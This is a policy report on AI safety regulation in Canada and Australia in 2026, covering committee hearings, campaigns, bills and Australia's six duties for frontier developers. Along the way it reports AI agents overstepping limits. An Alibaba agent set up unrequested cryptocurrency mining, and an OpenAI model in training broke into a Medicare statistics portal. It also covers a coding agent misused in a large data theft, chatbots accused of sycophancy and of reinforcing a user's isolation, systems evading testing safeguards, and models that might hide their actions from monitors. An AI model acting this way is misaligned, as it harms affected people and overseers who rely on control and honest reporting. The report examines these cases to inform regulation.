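INDU studied a more commercial subject, the opportunities, risks and regulation of AI in Canada's strategic industries. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié returned to the committee on 9 March 2026 and began with his evidence on AIDA two years earlier, when he had asked MPs to restrict systems with dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves or refusing to shut down. Parliament hadn't passed that or any other AI rule. He told MPs that a jump in capabilities over the previous few weeks had produced AI agents with such dangerous capabilities.

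He gave two examples, which appear in the record of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. In the first, hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into Mexican government systems and steal data on more than 100 million people, and the agent planned and carried out most of the operation. In the second, the Chinese company Alibaba discovered that one of its agents, given an unrelated task, had set up an elaborate hack to mine cryptocurrency.

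The Mexican case is one of misuse, since the agent did what its users wanted. The Alibaba case is closer to what safety advocates mean by loss of control, because nobody had asked for the cryptocurrency. Neither involved a system that people couldn't stop. Tessari L'Allié told Raquel Dancho that AI that humans could permanently lose control of probably didn't exist yet but might soon, and compared the situation to driving towards a city and reaching the suburbs.

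Dancho asked whether the main effect was to make hackers more competent. He agreed that this was part of it, but said that an agent able to steal or rent computing power and copy itself would be more like a disease living in the country's networks than a tool.

He wanted the government to treat AI as a national security emergency, lead talks on a treaty and prepare Canada's defences. He thought the United States and China might sign a treaty once they realised they had no alternative, and that Canada could lay the groundwork before then. The defences would include better monitoring of AI agents on Canadian networks, plans for shutting down malfunctioning ones, and joint exercises to prepare for large-scale attacks.

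His evidence poorly supports his request for an immediate moratorium on the newest agents. The Mexican hack and the Alibaba incident both happened outside Canada, and a Canadian moratorium would not have prevented either. Attackers abroad could keep using agents against Canadian hospitals while Canadian companies lost access to the same tools for defence. The monitoring and shutdown plans don't have this problem, and would be useful even if he is wrong about loss of control.

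David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, agreed about the security risks but focused on AI's effect on jobs. He had led a team at Anthropic that tested whether the company's AI could pursue hidden agendas, and he belongs to the government's advisory group on safe AI. He expected AI to match or beat people at almost all important white-collar work within roughly five to ten years. He said new jobs would appear, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, but AI would eventually do those better too.

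He then argued that states invest in schools and health partly because they need productive citizens. If machines do the work, a government gets a better return from data centres and power plants, and workers lose the leverage they get from being able to strike or leave. Citizens, no longer needed for growth, would become "troublesome wards of the state". He said no country could opt out, because those that kept relying on people would fall behind.

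Duvenaud's premise about jobs is harder to doubt now than it was a few years ago. The political step in his argument is less certain. Norway gets a large share of its income from oil, which needs few workers, and still looks after its citizens well, though it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. People can also withhold their votes, not just their labour. But if Duvenaud is right, tests for dangerous capabilities would do nothing about this problem, because it could happen with AI that works exactly as its developers intended.

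The strongest opponent of new regulation at the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) was Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, who appeared on 1 June 2026. Ted Falk, a Conservative, asked him what had been most wrong with AIDA. Sookman said that the government wrote it without consulting the public, gave all the authority to one ministry, left nearly everything to regulations, and tried to regulate a technology instead of its uses. In 2023, Teresa Scassa had also criticized the lack of consultation and the reliance on regulations. Sookman's last criticism is unfair to Champagne's amendments, which listed seven classes of use, but it does apply to the duties for general-purpose systems.

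Sookman has negotiated hundreds of technology contracts, some of them while AIDA was before parliament. He explained that an AI product often passes through a chain of developers, consultants and customers, and each contract has to settle who carries the legal risk. When Canadian law differs from American law, or might soon, negotiations take longer and sometimes stop. Because Canada is a small market, foreign companies may launch elsewhere first. Sookman (2026), in *AI Regulation in Canada*, adds that this would not make AI in Canada safer and would only give Canadians a smaller part in building it.

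He also rejected the claim, which Good Ancestors had made to the Australian government, that regulation speeds up adoption by building trust. He said Canadians and others worry about AI but use it anyway because it is useful, and that lawyers have adopted it even though it is well known to make things up. The EU has the strictest rules and no visible advantage in adoption. The University of Melbourne's survey of Australians is consistent with his argument. This makes faster adoption a poor reason for Canada to pass an AI law, but it doesn't show that Canada needs no such law.

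Sookman made an exception for increasingly autonomous frontier systems that might cause catastrophes and for AI that controls critical infrastructure, where he thought caution was justified. The definition of catastrophic risk he gave covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. The model would have to contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

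He pointed to California, where large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, and to a similar law in New York. He wasn't recommending any particular statute, but a Canadian version of the Californian law would largely avoid his main objection to Canadian rules, which was that they would differ from those of larger markets. The companies it covered would already be doing what it required. It would be much less than Leahy or Tessari L'Allié wanted, but probably more than Canada could get any other way in the short term.

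Most of the evidence INDU heard that day was about other things. Ewan Reid, who runs a company that puts AI on spacecraft, complained about depending on foreign suppliers. OpenAI had bought a firm whose service his company used to train its models, then shut the service down. He wanted a regulator to make AI companies, especially foreign ones, hand over training data and logs and prove that sensitive Canadian data stayed in Canada. His reason was national sovereignty, but the logs would also be useful to anyone checking a model for dangerous abilities.

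### The Senate's studies

The Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology took a broader approach than either House committee, with terms of reference that covered AI's impact in Canada in general. Senator Rosemary Moodie of Ontario chairs the committee.

Moodie also opened an inquiry into the need for safe and productive AI. A Senate inquiry is a debate in the chamber that ends without a vote, not a committee study. In a speech on 9 June 2026, recorded in the Senate of Canada's *Need for Safe and Productive Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a senator mentioned an article published the day before about technology companies uniting against AI-designed biological weapons. The senator raised this catastrophic risk alongside everyday subjects, including doctors' notes and students' research.

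The Senate human rights committee's study concentrated on marginalised groups and on work, which its chair described as an internationally recognised human right, according to the Senate of Canada. The Senate transport and communications committee heard from Leahy, who by April 2026 was ControlAI's US director, on a panel with Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary law professor who told senators that Canada needed to update its laws for AI. That month, The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026) covered a call for a ban by a Senate witness, who said superintelligence threatened democracy as well as human survival.

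### ControlAI's statement and the lawmakers who backed it

ControlAI launched its Canadian campaign at the start of June 2026, days before the national AI strategy came out. Supporters of its *Campaign Statement* agree that protecting Canadians from superintelligence, whether developed in Canada or abroad, must be a national security priority. They call on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence.

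More than 30 MPs and senators gave their support, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. ControlAI and the tracker between them name 16:

| Chamber and party | Named supporters |
|---|---|
| House of Commons, Liberal | Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson, Steven Guilbeault |
| House of Commons, Conservative | William Stevenson, Joël Godin, Cathay Wagantall, Arnold Viersen |
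| House of Commons, Bloc Québécois | Martin Champoux, on behalf of the party's MPs |
| House of Commons, independent | Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay |
| Senate, various groups | Colin Deacon, Tony Loffreda, Kim Pate, Paulette Senior, Judy A. White, Jim Quinn, Mary Jane McCallum |

The total passes 30 only because Champoux signed for all the Bloc's MPs, who make up at least about half of the supporters. A whole party's support helps ControlAI more in a committee vote than support from scattered individuals, but one decision by a party's leadership is weaker evidence of persuasion than 20 separate decisions by MPs. The named supporters include no New Democrats or Greens. The three Liberals have all served in cabinet, which gives their support some weight, but they can't commit the government.

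ControlAI recruited supporters mainly through private briefings, which by its own count had reached over a quarter of the members of the two houses. It also lists appearances before two House and two Senate committees. To support the statement, a lawmaker only has to send an email, and ControlAI then adds their name and photograph to the campaign page.

The public has a smaller role. ControlAI offers a tool that helps people write to their MP in a minute or two, and runs local chapters for those who want to do more. Its Canadian pages list the number of lawmakers briefed, but not the number of letters sent or meetings between constituents and MPs. Da Rui and Fournes think politicians act only when voters press them, so they would consider those missing figures more important.

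Signing the statement doesn't oblige anyone to introduce a bill, vote a certain way or raise the subject in parliament. The statement is also less demanding than Leahy's evidence, in which he asked for a ban on Canadian soil. It only describes the danger in Canada as a priority and leaves the prohibition to an international agreement. In September 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence outright, whereas Canadian supporters had endorsed negotiating an international agreement.

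The statement defines superintelligent AI by its effects, as systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. This is a weakness because an inspector would need to recognise such a system before it did any of these things. A treaty would therefore have to specify something measurable, such as the precursors Alfour described. Enforcing it would probably mean monitoring data centres, and an MP who supports the statement may not want foreign inspectors in the ones that Ottawa is trying to attract.

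The other weakness is the claim that scientists and company leaders have warned of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". In the 2023 statement that Leahy and Alfour quoted to MPs, the signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They were comparing how much attention the dangers deserve, without estimating that the dangers were equally large.

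Krueger, who endorsed the campaign along with Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, answers people who would prefer ordinary regulation by arguing that developers couldn't currently comply with any effective regulation because they don't understand what they are building. If he is right, a strict safety standard would have the same effect as a ban for now. But a standard would let a company proceed once it could show that its system was safe, and ControlAI's text contains no such condition.

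### Bill C-34 and chatbots

The government's own bill dealt with a more immediate problem, harm from AI chatbots. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would give the companies behind the chatbots a duty to act responsibly, according to The Canadian Press' *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). They would have to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate harmful content and have protocols for a crisis, such as a user talking about suicide, self-harm or violence.

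A new digital safety regulator would enforce the law, but the government expects to need 18 months to set it up after the bill passes. Solomon promised in September that the regulator would be able to fine large technology companies "billions of dollars". BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026) gives the maximum fine as C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, the same figures as in AIDA. A 3% fine would exceed C$1 billion only for a company with annual revenue above about C$33 billion, so his description fits few companies other than the very largest. The same regulator would oversee privacy in the private sector under the new privacy bill.

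Tessari L'Allié called C-34 "an important first step", provided the bill and its regulations were well written. As an example of a good rule, he said a chatbot that detects signs of suicidal thinking should have to direct the user to help and end the conversation (rdnewsnow, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*, 2026).

Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in British Columbia, wanted more than crisis protocols. He said chatbots tend to agree with their users because people like it, and that this can be dangerous for someone with delusions. He also worried about people who form what feels like a close relationship with a company's product. Crisis protocols would do little about either problem, since both can develop over months of conversations in which nobody mentions self-harm.

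The bill came in the same month as a lawsuit by Kristie Carrier, a New Brunswick mother whose daughter Alice died by suicide in July 2025. Carrier alleges that ChatGPT first directed Alice to seek help but later reinforced harmful views and pushed her into isolation. No court has tested the allegations. Tessari L'Allié thought that rules like those in C-34 would probably have saved many lives, possibly including Alice's. That is plausible but hard to know from one case, and directing Alice to seek help, as ChatGPT allegedly did at first, is roughly what such rules would require.

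AIGS Canada, a group worried about human extinction, supported C-34, a bill on chatbot conversations. The bill would create a regulator with binding powers over AI companies, which the group had wanted since 2023, and parliament could give that regulator more duties later. The reported duties all concern what a chatbot tells its users. None would make a company test whether a model could help with biological weapons, or stop it from training a model it couldn't control.

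### The autumn of 2026

The argument about extinction became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI development should slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". President Trump called it all a hoax.

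Solomon was at a conference in Montreal that week. According to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026), he said the growing appetite for regulation was a "good thing". Asked whether AI posed an existential risk, he replied, "We take all the risks seriously", and added that the warnings weren't new and Canada had already acted. His examples were the extra money for the safety institute and an investment with Germany of up to C$300 million in LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop AI that is trustworthy from the start. (A November news report put the two countries' investment at C$150 million.)

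Both commitments are real, and the second is large, but neither restrains a company that is building frontier AI now. Solomon later explained the reasoning behind the LawZero investment: "To solve the alignment problem, you've got to build better AI." Bengio's project might produce a safer kind of system, but companies would still have to choose it over their own, and they might not if it were weaker or came later.

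Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, shared a panel with Solomon and disagreed with Amodei. He objected to a request that the US government relax competition law so that AI companies could cooperate on safety. He thought relaxing the law would let a few Silicon Valley firms set the standards and "pull up the ladder behind them". He also called it misleading to put a number such as 10% on the chance of extinction, since such figures are guesses.

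Gomez is right that nobody has calculated the 10% estimate, but nobody has calculated an estimate close to zero either, and a government has to decide what to do with the guesses it has. His worry about competition supports public regulation more than it counts against it, because parliament would write the standard instead of Anthropic. As a smaller rival of these firms, Cohere also had its own interest in the answer.

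The government's main proposal was an international "technology stability board", which Carney wanted to model on the Financial Stability Board he once chaired. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies. It agrees on standards but can't enforce them, so its members have to write them into their own laws. A similar body for AI could agree on how to test models or report incidents, but Canada would then need a law to make companies comply.

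On 22 September, Canada and 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway and South Africa, issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly. Carney signed it. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) quotes the signatories as warning of "serious risks to safety and security" from frontier models. They cited AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They wanted UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

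This came closer to ControlAI's position than anything a Canadian government had signed before, particularly on verification. But it contained no ban, and the countries agreed only to "explore" an institution, not to create one. Trump told the same assembly that day that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. Most of the leading developers are American, so an institution without the United States could verify very little of the most important AI development.

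Solomon was cautious about Canada's role. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that he had already discussed a new safety organisation with his foreign counterparts. The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) quoted him the day after the UN statement as saying that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners". When reporters asked if Canada was leading, he didn't claim that it was. Six months earlier, Tessari L'Allié had told INDU that convening such talks was Canada's strongest option.

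In November, Canada joined a declaration in Paris on AI safety and security. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among the companies that took part. In the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the participants accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks of frontier models alone. They also describe advanced AI as an unprecedented driver of progress. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* discusses the criticism that the declaration relies on voluntary standards.

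On 10 November, a reporter in Vancouver asked Solomon whether Canada had enough safeguards, and he answered more directly than he had in Montreal (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*). He said that Canada already regulates AI in products such as medical devices, but that the frontier was "a real concern" because a system could go "rogue" and do something its developers didn't expect. As a domestic response, he listed the safety institute, the new regulator, and legislation on deepfakes, surveillance pricing and the right to have personal data deleted. None of that legislation deals with rogue systems. A week later, Euronews reported that the prime minister was still pressing for international rules (*Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026).

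Canada approached the end of 2026 with no law on frontier AI and no government bill for one. In Vancouver, Solomon described the privacy changes and the digital regulator as still plans. INDU opened its hearings in March and was still calling witnesses in June. The ethics committee and the three Senate committees had all taken evidence on AI since late 2025.

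## Australia's plan for binding duties on AI developers, 2026

At the start of 2026, the Australian government's policy was to rely on existing laws to deal with AI, and it repeated this to the Senate on 1 April. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory national standards for AI, but they were mostly about data centres and copyright. In September, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a government health data portal. On 10 November, the government announced six duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them, but it did not set a date for the bill.

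### From a roundtable to a speech

AI safety experts had unusually good access to ministers two months before Albanese changed course. On 14 May, the Minderoo Foundation brought experts in AI safety, governance, economics and national security to Parliament House. According to its *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* (2026), Tim Ayres, Andrew Charlton and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles attended, along with other MPs.

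The foundation gave its report the slogan "Building trust in AI. Unlocking adoption", the economic argument Good Ancestors had made to the Treasury in 2025. The experts discussed how Australia could attract investment and keep some "agency" over AI while building public trust. A government that wanted data centres could agree with most of this without committing to regulate any AI models.

In his speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Albanese announced a set of "Australian Standards for AI". The Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests* explains what they would require. Companies that run large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their power use when the grid needed it, and use as little water as possible. The government had published similar expectations in March that had no legal force. Albanese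 also promised that no company would train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control.

A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the standards. Albanese planned to discuss them with state and territory leaders in August and to legislate early in 2027.

*Australian AI Update* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, calls the plan a reversal of the government's earlier reliance on voluntary guidance and existing law. The legal form did change, since the government now wanted binding rules written specifically for AI, but hardly any of the plan concerned frontier risk. The government's press release listed safety among the requirements, after energy and water, and did not mention dangerous capabilities or loss of control. A company could have met every energy and water rule for its data centre while training a model there that could help someone design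 a pathogen.

Kuang (2026), in *Australia is changing course on AI*, reports Albanese saying that the government would not try to pass laws against every risk, because that could drive investment away. The day after the speech, Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *From Principles to Power Points* that businesses still didn't know how the standards would treat "high-risk" uses of AI, whether the Office of AI would enforce anything, or how the plan related to the mandatory guardrails that the government had dropped.

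The public argument was also about other subjects, and nobody Kuang quoted mentioned catastrophic risk. Greens senator David Shoebridge complained that the Office of AI had no statutory powers and dismissed it as "a single door in his office". Opposition leader Angus Taylor expected it to add bureaucracy and slow the use of AI. Lizzie O'Shea, who chairs Digital Rights Watch, supported the office but worried that faster approvals for data centres would take land, power and water from homes and renewable energy projects. Greenpeace wanted a halt to data centre approvals until binding rules were in place.

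Copyright mattered most to Anthropic, a frontier developer that had lobbied the government for clarity on copyright law in connection with a possible A$21.6 billion investment in Australia. After the speech, the company said it respected the announcement and would take its responsibility to meet the new requirements "seriously".

The following week, six ministers published five priorities for AI safety. According to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, they were:

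- a "digital duty of care" that would make companies design their services to prevent harm
- a second round of privacy reform
- safety in workplaces that use AI
- consumer law on matters such as surveillance pricing, where a shop uses a customer's personal data to set a price, and AI agents that buy things
- rules for automated decisions by federal agencies

Digital rights groups had asked for much of this, including Electronic Frontiers Australia, which had wanted a stronger Privacy Act. The only part about frontier AI described work that the AI Safety Institute had already begun. The institute had started testing frontier systems, set up research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) with CSIRO, the national science agency, and finished a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks of several AI agents interacting. Fraser (2026) welcomed the renewed energy in AI policy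 and noted that the AI Safety Institute had recently got a general manager.

### The Medicare portal and the rapid review

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model still in training gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's universal health care scheme. The model reached some files that were not public. Albanese said it obtained no personal details, and Marles said the data was aggregated and had since become public.

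The government didn't find out about the breach for three months. OpenAI eventually emailed a generic inbox that officials check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken too long. OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its slow response.

The damage was small, but the incident closely resembled a risk that safety advocates had warned about. Good Ancestors' stress test of August 2025 had included agents that take unauthorised actions, such as breaking into a database, and most of the experts surveyed thought the government's measures against such agents were inadequate.

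Nobody had told the model to break in, so this was a loss of control in a limited sense. Nothing about the incident suggests that OpenAI couldn't have stopped the model once staff noticed. Still, the incident is better evidence than the laboratory tests advocates had relied on in 2024, because the model got into a real government system. It also weakened the case for voluntary reporting, since OpenAI, one of the world's best-funded AI companies, had taken three months to report it by email.

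The government commissioned a rapid review in September and released its 18 recommendations on 10 November. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), Albanese accepted all of them. The reviewers recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules. A government can accept such recommendations and still decide against the changes, but Albanese announced a reporting duty the same day.

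Criminal law could matter more in the long run. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the Medicare breach broke any Australian law. Hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew and intended, and here no person intended to hack anything. The reviewers raised the idea of a "failure to prevent" offence, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Such offences make a company liable for not taking reasonable steps to stop a wrong, so a prosecutor would not need to show that anyone at the company intended it.

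### The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence

Parliament had set up its own inquiry on 20 August, before anyone in the government knew about the breach. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence included members of both houses. Labor MP Jo Briskey chaired it, and Liberal senator Jonno Duniam was her deputy. The committee had 14 terms of reference, and the public had until 14 September to send submissions.

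That was less time than the four weeks allowed in 2024, which had been too short for Good Ancestors to organise a joint submission on the guardrails. One citizen started a petition, *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), hosted by the campaign group GetUp and addressed to Kate Chaney, whom it described as the committee's only independent member. The petitioner counted 16 working days from when the committee was created to the deadline, and wanted parliament to extend the deadline. The petitioner also suspected that Labor and the Coalition had already decided on the findings.

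The petitioner described AI as mostly a technology for surveillance and consumer manipulation, and objected to data centres that local communities didn't want. The petitioner also objected to Marles's upcoming trip to the United States, whose aims included making Australia a second home for Anthropic. Like many of the people who wrote to politicians about AI that year, the petitioner was not mainly worried about extinction.

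In early October, the committee heard from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. He apologised again for the June breach and said the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model accessed the internet in a way it wasn't supposed to. He also said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

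Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who had campaigned for a safety institute, wrote in *The Guardian* on 7 October that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. When Walsh appeared as a witness two weeks later, Duniam demanded to know why he hadn't sent the committee harder questions himself. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) describes the hearing as awkward.

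Both men had a point. Members of parliament are responsible for their own questions and have staff to help write them. But few MPs know enough about how companies train AI models to press an executive on the details, and the committee was working fast. An expert who supplies questions before a hearing will probably get more out of it than one who reviews it afterwards. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié's group in Canada benefited from doing something similar in March, when an MP used its white paper to question him.

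Darcie Newland, who works on gender-based violence at the Working with Women Alliance, made a broader criticism in The Point, a site run by the think tank the Australia Institute. She wrote that the committee had given AI companies free rein to advertise. She was more worried that talk of systems escaping human control was "eclipsing what AI is already doing". Her examples were sexualised images that abusers make from ordinary photographs, synthetic child abuse material, and discrimination in hiring, housing and health care. She said the committee had not asked the companies about any of these.

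Newland also noticed that the government contradicted itself. When it proposed the digital duty of care, it described technology companies as unable to put safety ahead of profit. In discussions of AI and national security, it welcomed many of the same kinds of companies as partners and asked how to attract their money. The description also fits the July speech.

Her claim that existential risk crowds out present harms is weaker. Nearly all of the five priorities that ministers published in July were about present harms, and she acknowledges that the duty of care would cover chatbots. If either subject had been crowded out of Australian policy by then, it was frontier risk. The November plan supports her claim better, because it would do little about a faked photograph.

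### Early advice with notes from the prime minister's office

On the night of 12 October, the committee sent Albanese a letter with its early advice, more than six pages long. On safety, according to Xinhua, it recommended that the government:

- place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents
- give security agencies early access to new models, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia
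- review the protection of all its data repositories immediately
- set up a continuing parliamentary inquiry to monitor AI and quickly review new regulation

Placing government experts inside AI companies would be a strong measure. Some nuclear regulators also post inspectors at power plants, because someone who is there every day sees problems that don't make it into a report. In June, such an expert might have told the Australian government about the breach within days. But most frontier developers do their work in the United States, and Australia can't send inspectors into their offices there unless the company, and probably the US government, agrees.

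The condition that security agencies get early access would apply only to companies that wanted to train models in Australia, so its value depends on how many do.

Senator David Pocock said the prime minister's office had checked the letter before the committee sent it. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the news agency AAP saw a copy with notes from a senior adviser, who suggested several changes and wrote "fine" beside some passages. Pocock feared that the government was using the committee for political purposes. Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently. Briskey said not every member agreed with the overall approach, but they had reached consensus on the letter.

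The notes give the petition some support, though not quite for its theory. They suggest that Albanese's office wanted no surprises, but they don't show a deal between the two large parties. For anyone trying to influence the committee, the office's caution also meant that a recommendation might need approval from an adviser who had not heard the evidence. But advice that a government has approved in advance is more likely to become policy.

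### The six duties

Albanese announced the new plan on 10 November, four weeks after the letter. Under it, frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia would have to:

1. keep security controls in place at every stage of a model's development and deployment
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models
3. notify the government quickly of incidents
4. allow independent evaluation of their models
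5. publish and maintain safety and security frameworks, which set out how the company manages risk
6. comply with updated standards as the technology changes

The incidents covered by the third duty include "misaligned behaviour", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. A company might therefore have to report such behaviour even if no outsider was involved. Tony Burke, the home affairs and cyber security minister, said companies should report "immediately" when AI goes rogue.

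A new AI safety regulator would monitor compliance and could impose "significant" penalties. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute. That would make up for the institute's lack of enforcement powers. The government has not stated the size of the penalties. It has also published no estimate of compliance costs, according to EconoTimes, and wants to consult before releasing more details.

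The timetable is similarly vague. According to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026), the duties would go into the same bill as the July standards on data centres and copyright. In July the government expected to legislate early in 2027, but in November it gave no date. Combining the subjects could delay the duties, as happened in Canada, where an argument about a privacy tribunal held up AIDA for months. Copyright is the most likely cause of a similar delay in Australia, because artists and AI companies there want incompatible things.

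The government defines frontier AI as the most advanced models that exist at a given time, according to The New Indian Express. This answers one of the main objections to the 2024 guardrails, which would have treated every general-purpose model as high-risk. The University of Sydney's policy chatbot would no longer be covered. The definition also shifts to newer models as they appear, so it won't become obsolete as a fixed limit on computing power could.

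But a model doesn't become safe when a better one comes out. If a frontier model from 2026 can help someone attack a power grid, it will still be able to in 2028, when it may no longer count as frontier AI. This matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Parliament could keep the duties on any model that was at the frontier when its developer released it.

The plan would cover earlier stages of development than AIDA's amended text or most of the guardrails. Its first duty applies before a model goes on the market, which is when the Medicare breach happened.

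The plan is much less clear about what would happen after a bad test result. If independent evaluators found that a new chatbot could give expert help with a biological weapon, the company would have to manage that risk, and the regulator could presumably fine it for doing nothing. The government hasn't said whether it could keep the chatbot off the Australian market, who would choose the evaluators, or whether anyone would publish their findings. The 2024 guardrails also left these questions unanswered.

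Compulsory notification is also limited because no penalty can make a company report something it hasn't noticed. The rule would fail if a very capable model hid its actions, and safety advocates worry most about that kind of model. The duty would work best in cases like the one in June, where the developer eventually found out what its model had done but failed to tell anyone.

The sixth duty could be the most powerful or mean very little, depending on whether the regulator can write new standards itself. If it can, it could respond to a new danger within months, which it couldn't do if each update needed a new act of parliament. Teresa Scassa criticised AIDA as a blank cheque for leaving its details to later rules, and Australian critics may well say the same about this duty once its text is published.

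The EU and California already impose duties on the developers of the most powerful models, so Albanese's description of Australia as "a first mover in this space" is somewhat overstated. The overlap with those laws should make the Australian rules easier to comply with. It also makes them harder to oppose as an unusual demand from a small country.

### What advocates had asked for

Good Ancestors had been asking for some of these duties for more than a year. In a submission to the Home Affairs department, it asked for a law requiring frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a "model scorecard" of each model's capabilities, limitations and test results. It argued that companies' voluntary disclosures are unreliable. Independent reviewers have rated the industry's safety frameworks inadequate, companies don't use standard methods to test for dangerous abilities, and they often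 don't publish the results.

The fifth duty would make the frameworks compulsory, but the government has announced nothing like the scorecards. A framework sets out what a company promises to do about risk in general, so a company could publish an excellent one and still release a model that failed half its tests. A scorecard would let an outsider check how a particular model performed.

Good Ancestors also described a gap that the November plan leaves open. In the charity's scenario, Australia's cyber intelligence agency traces a series of attacks to a data centre in Sydney where AI models are running. The operator doesn't know exactly who its customers are, so it takes time to identify the one responsible. Meanwhile, the government can't use its critical infrastructure law to make the operator shut down the attacker's programs, because the law doesn't class the data centre as critical infrastructure.

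The six duties apply to companies that develop frontier models, so they wouldn't help much with an attacker who rents computers to run one. The July standards for data centres cover power and water. Since the government plans to regulate large data centres in the same bill, it could also require their operators to know who their customers are and to cut off an attacker on request. That would be a small change to the bill, and would be useful against human hackers as well as runaway agents.

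In 2025 the industry minister turned down both requests in PauseAI Australia's petition, which were for compulsory independent evaluations and a treaty to pause AI development. The November plan includes the evaluations. The government has shown no interest in the treaty, and the July speech was partly an invitation to build more AI in Australia.

Hunter Jay had complained that the government's April reply to the Senate ignored loss of control. The duty to report misaligned behaviour is the first proposed Australian rule that clearly deals with loss of control, although it applies only after the behaviour has occurred. It does not address his larger concern about what governments would do if nobody could align very capable systems.

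| Request | Who made it | In the November plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Good Ancestors | Yes |
| Published test results for each model | Good Ancestors | Not announced |
| Stronger safeguards for open-weight models | Good Ancestors | Not announced |
| Compulsory independent evaluations | PauseAI Australia | Yes, with no details on who does them |
| A treaty to pause frontier development | PauseAI Australia | No |
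| Independent experts inside AI companies | The joint committee | Not announced |
| Early access to models for security agencies | The joint committee | Not announced |

### Companies, sceptics and academics

OpenAI said it was studying the recommendations and would work with the government on the legislation. The Medicare breach had left it little room to object. Frontier companies also have practical reasons to accept rules like these, since they already publish safety frameworks and much of the rest resembles what California asks of them. Independent evaluation is the duty most likely to cause an argument, because it could mean giving outsiders access to an unreleased model.

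Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thought the standards would improve security when it was badly needed. But she argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. According to So, she wanted to "attract training compute to Australia", meaning the data centres where companies train their models, and named copyright licensing as the first and main barrier.

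Her argument about influence is partly sound, because a company that has spent billions of dollars on Australian data centres has more to lose than one that only sells its products in a small market. OpenAI is already involved in building a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney.

But the companies would also have influence over the government, which may hesitate to fine a company whose investment it is counting on. Albanese had said in July that too much legislation could drive investment away. Accepting Arabia's argument would also mean that artists give something up for the sake of safety. In July the government had ruled out a copyright exemption for AI training, and it would struggle to attract much frontier training without upsetting either the companies or the artists.

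Academics at Monash University mostly approved of the plan but wanted more, according to comments reprinted in the AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026). Chetan Arora, who studies how to specify what AI agents should do, called the plan "a genuinely good first step" but pointed out that reporting only tells the government about a breach after it happens. In his view, the Medicare breach began as a failure of permissions, because the agent had a vague goal and no rule telling it to stop when a website denied it access.

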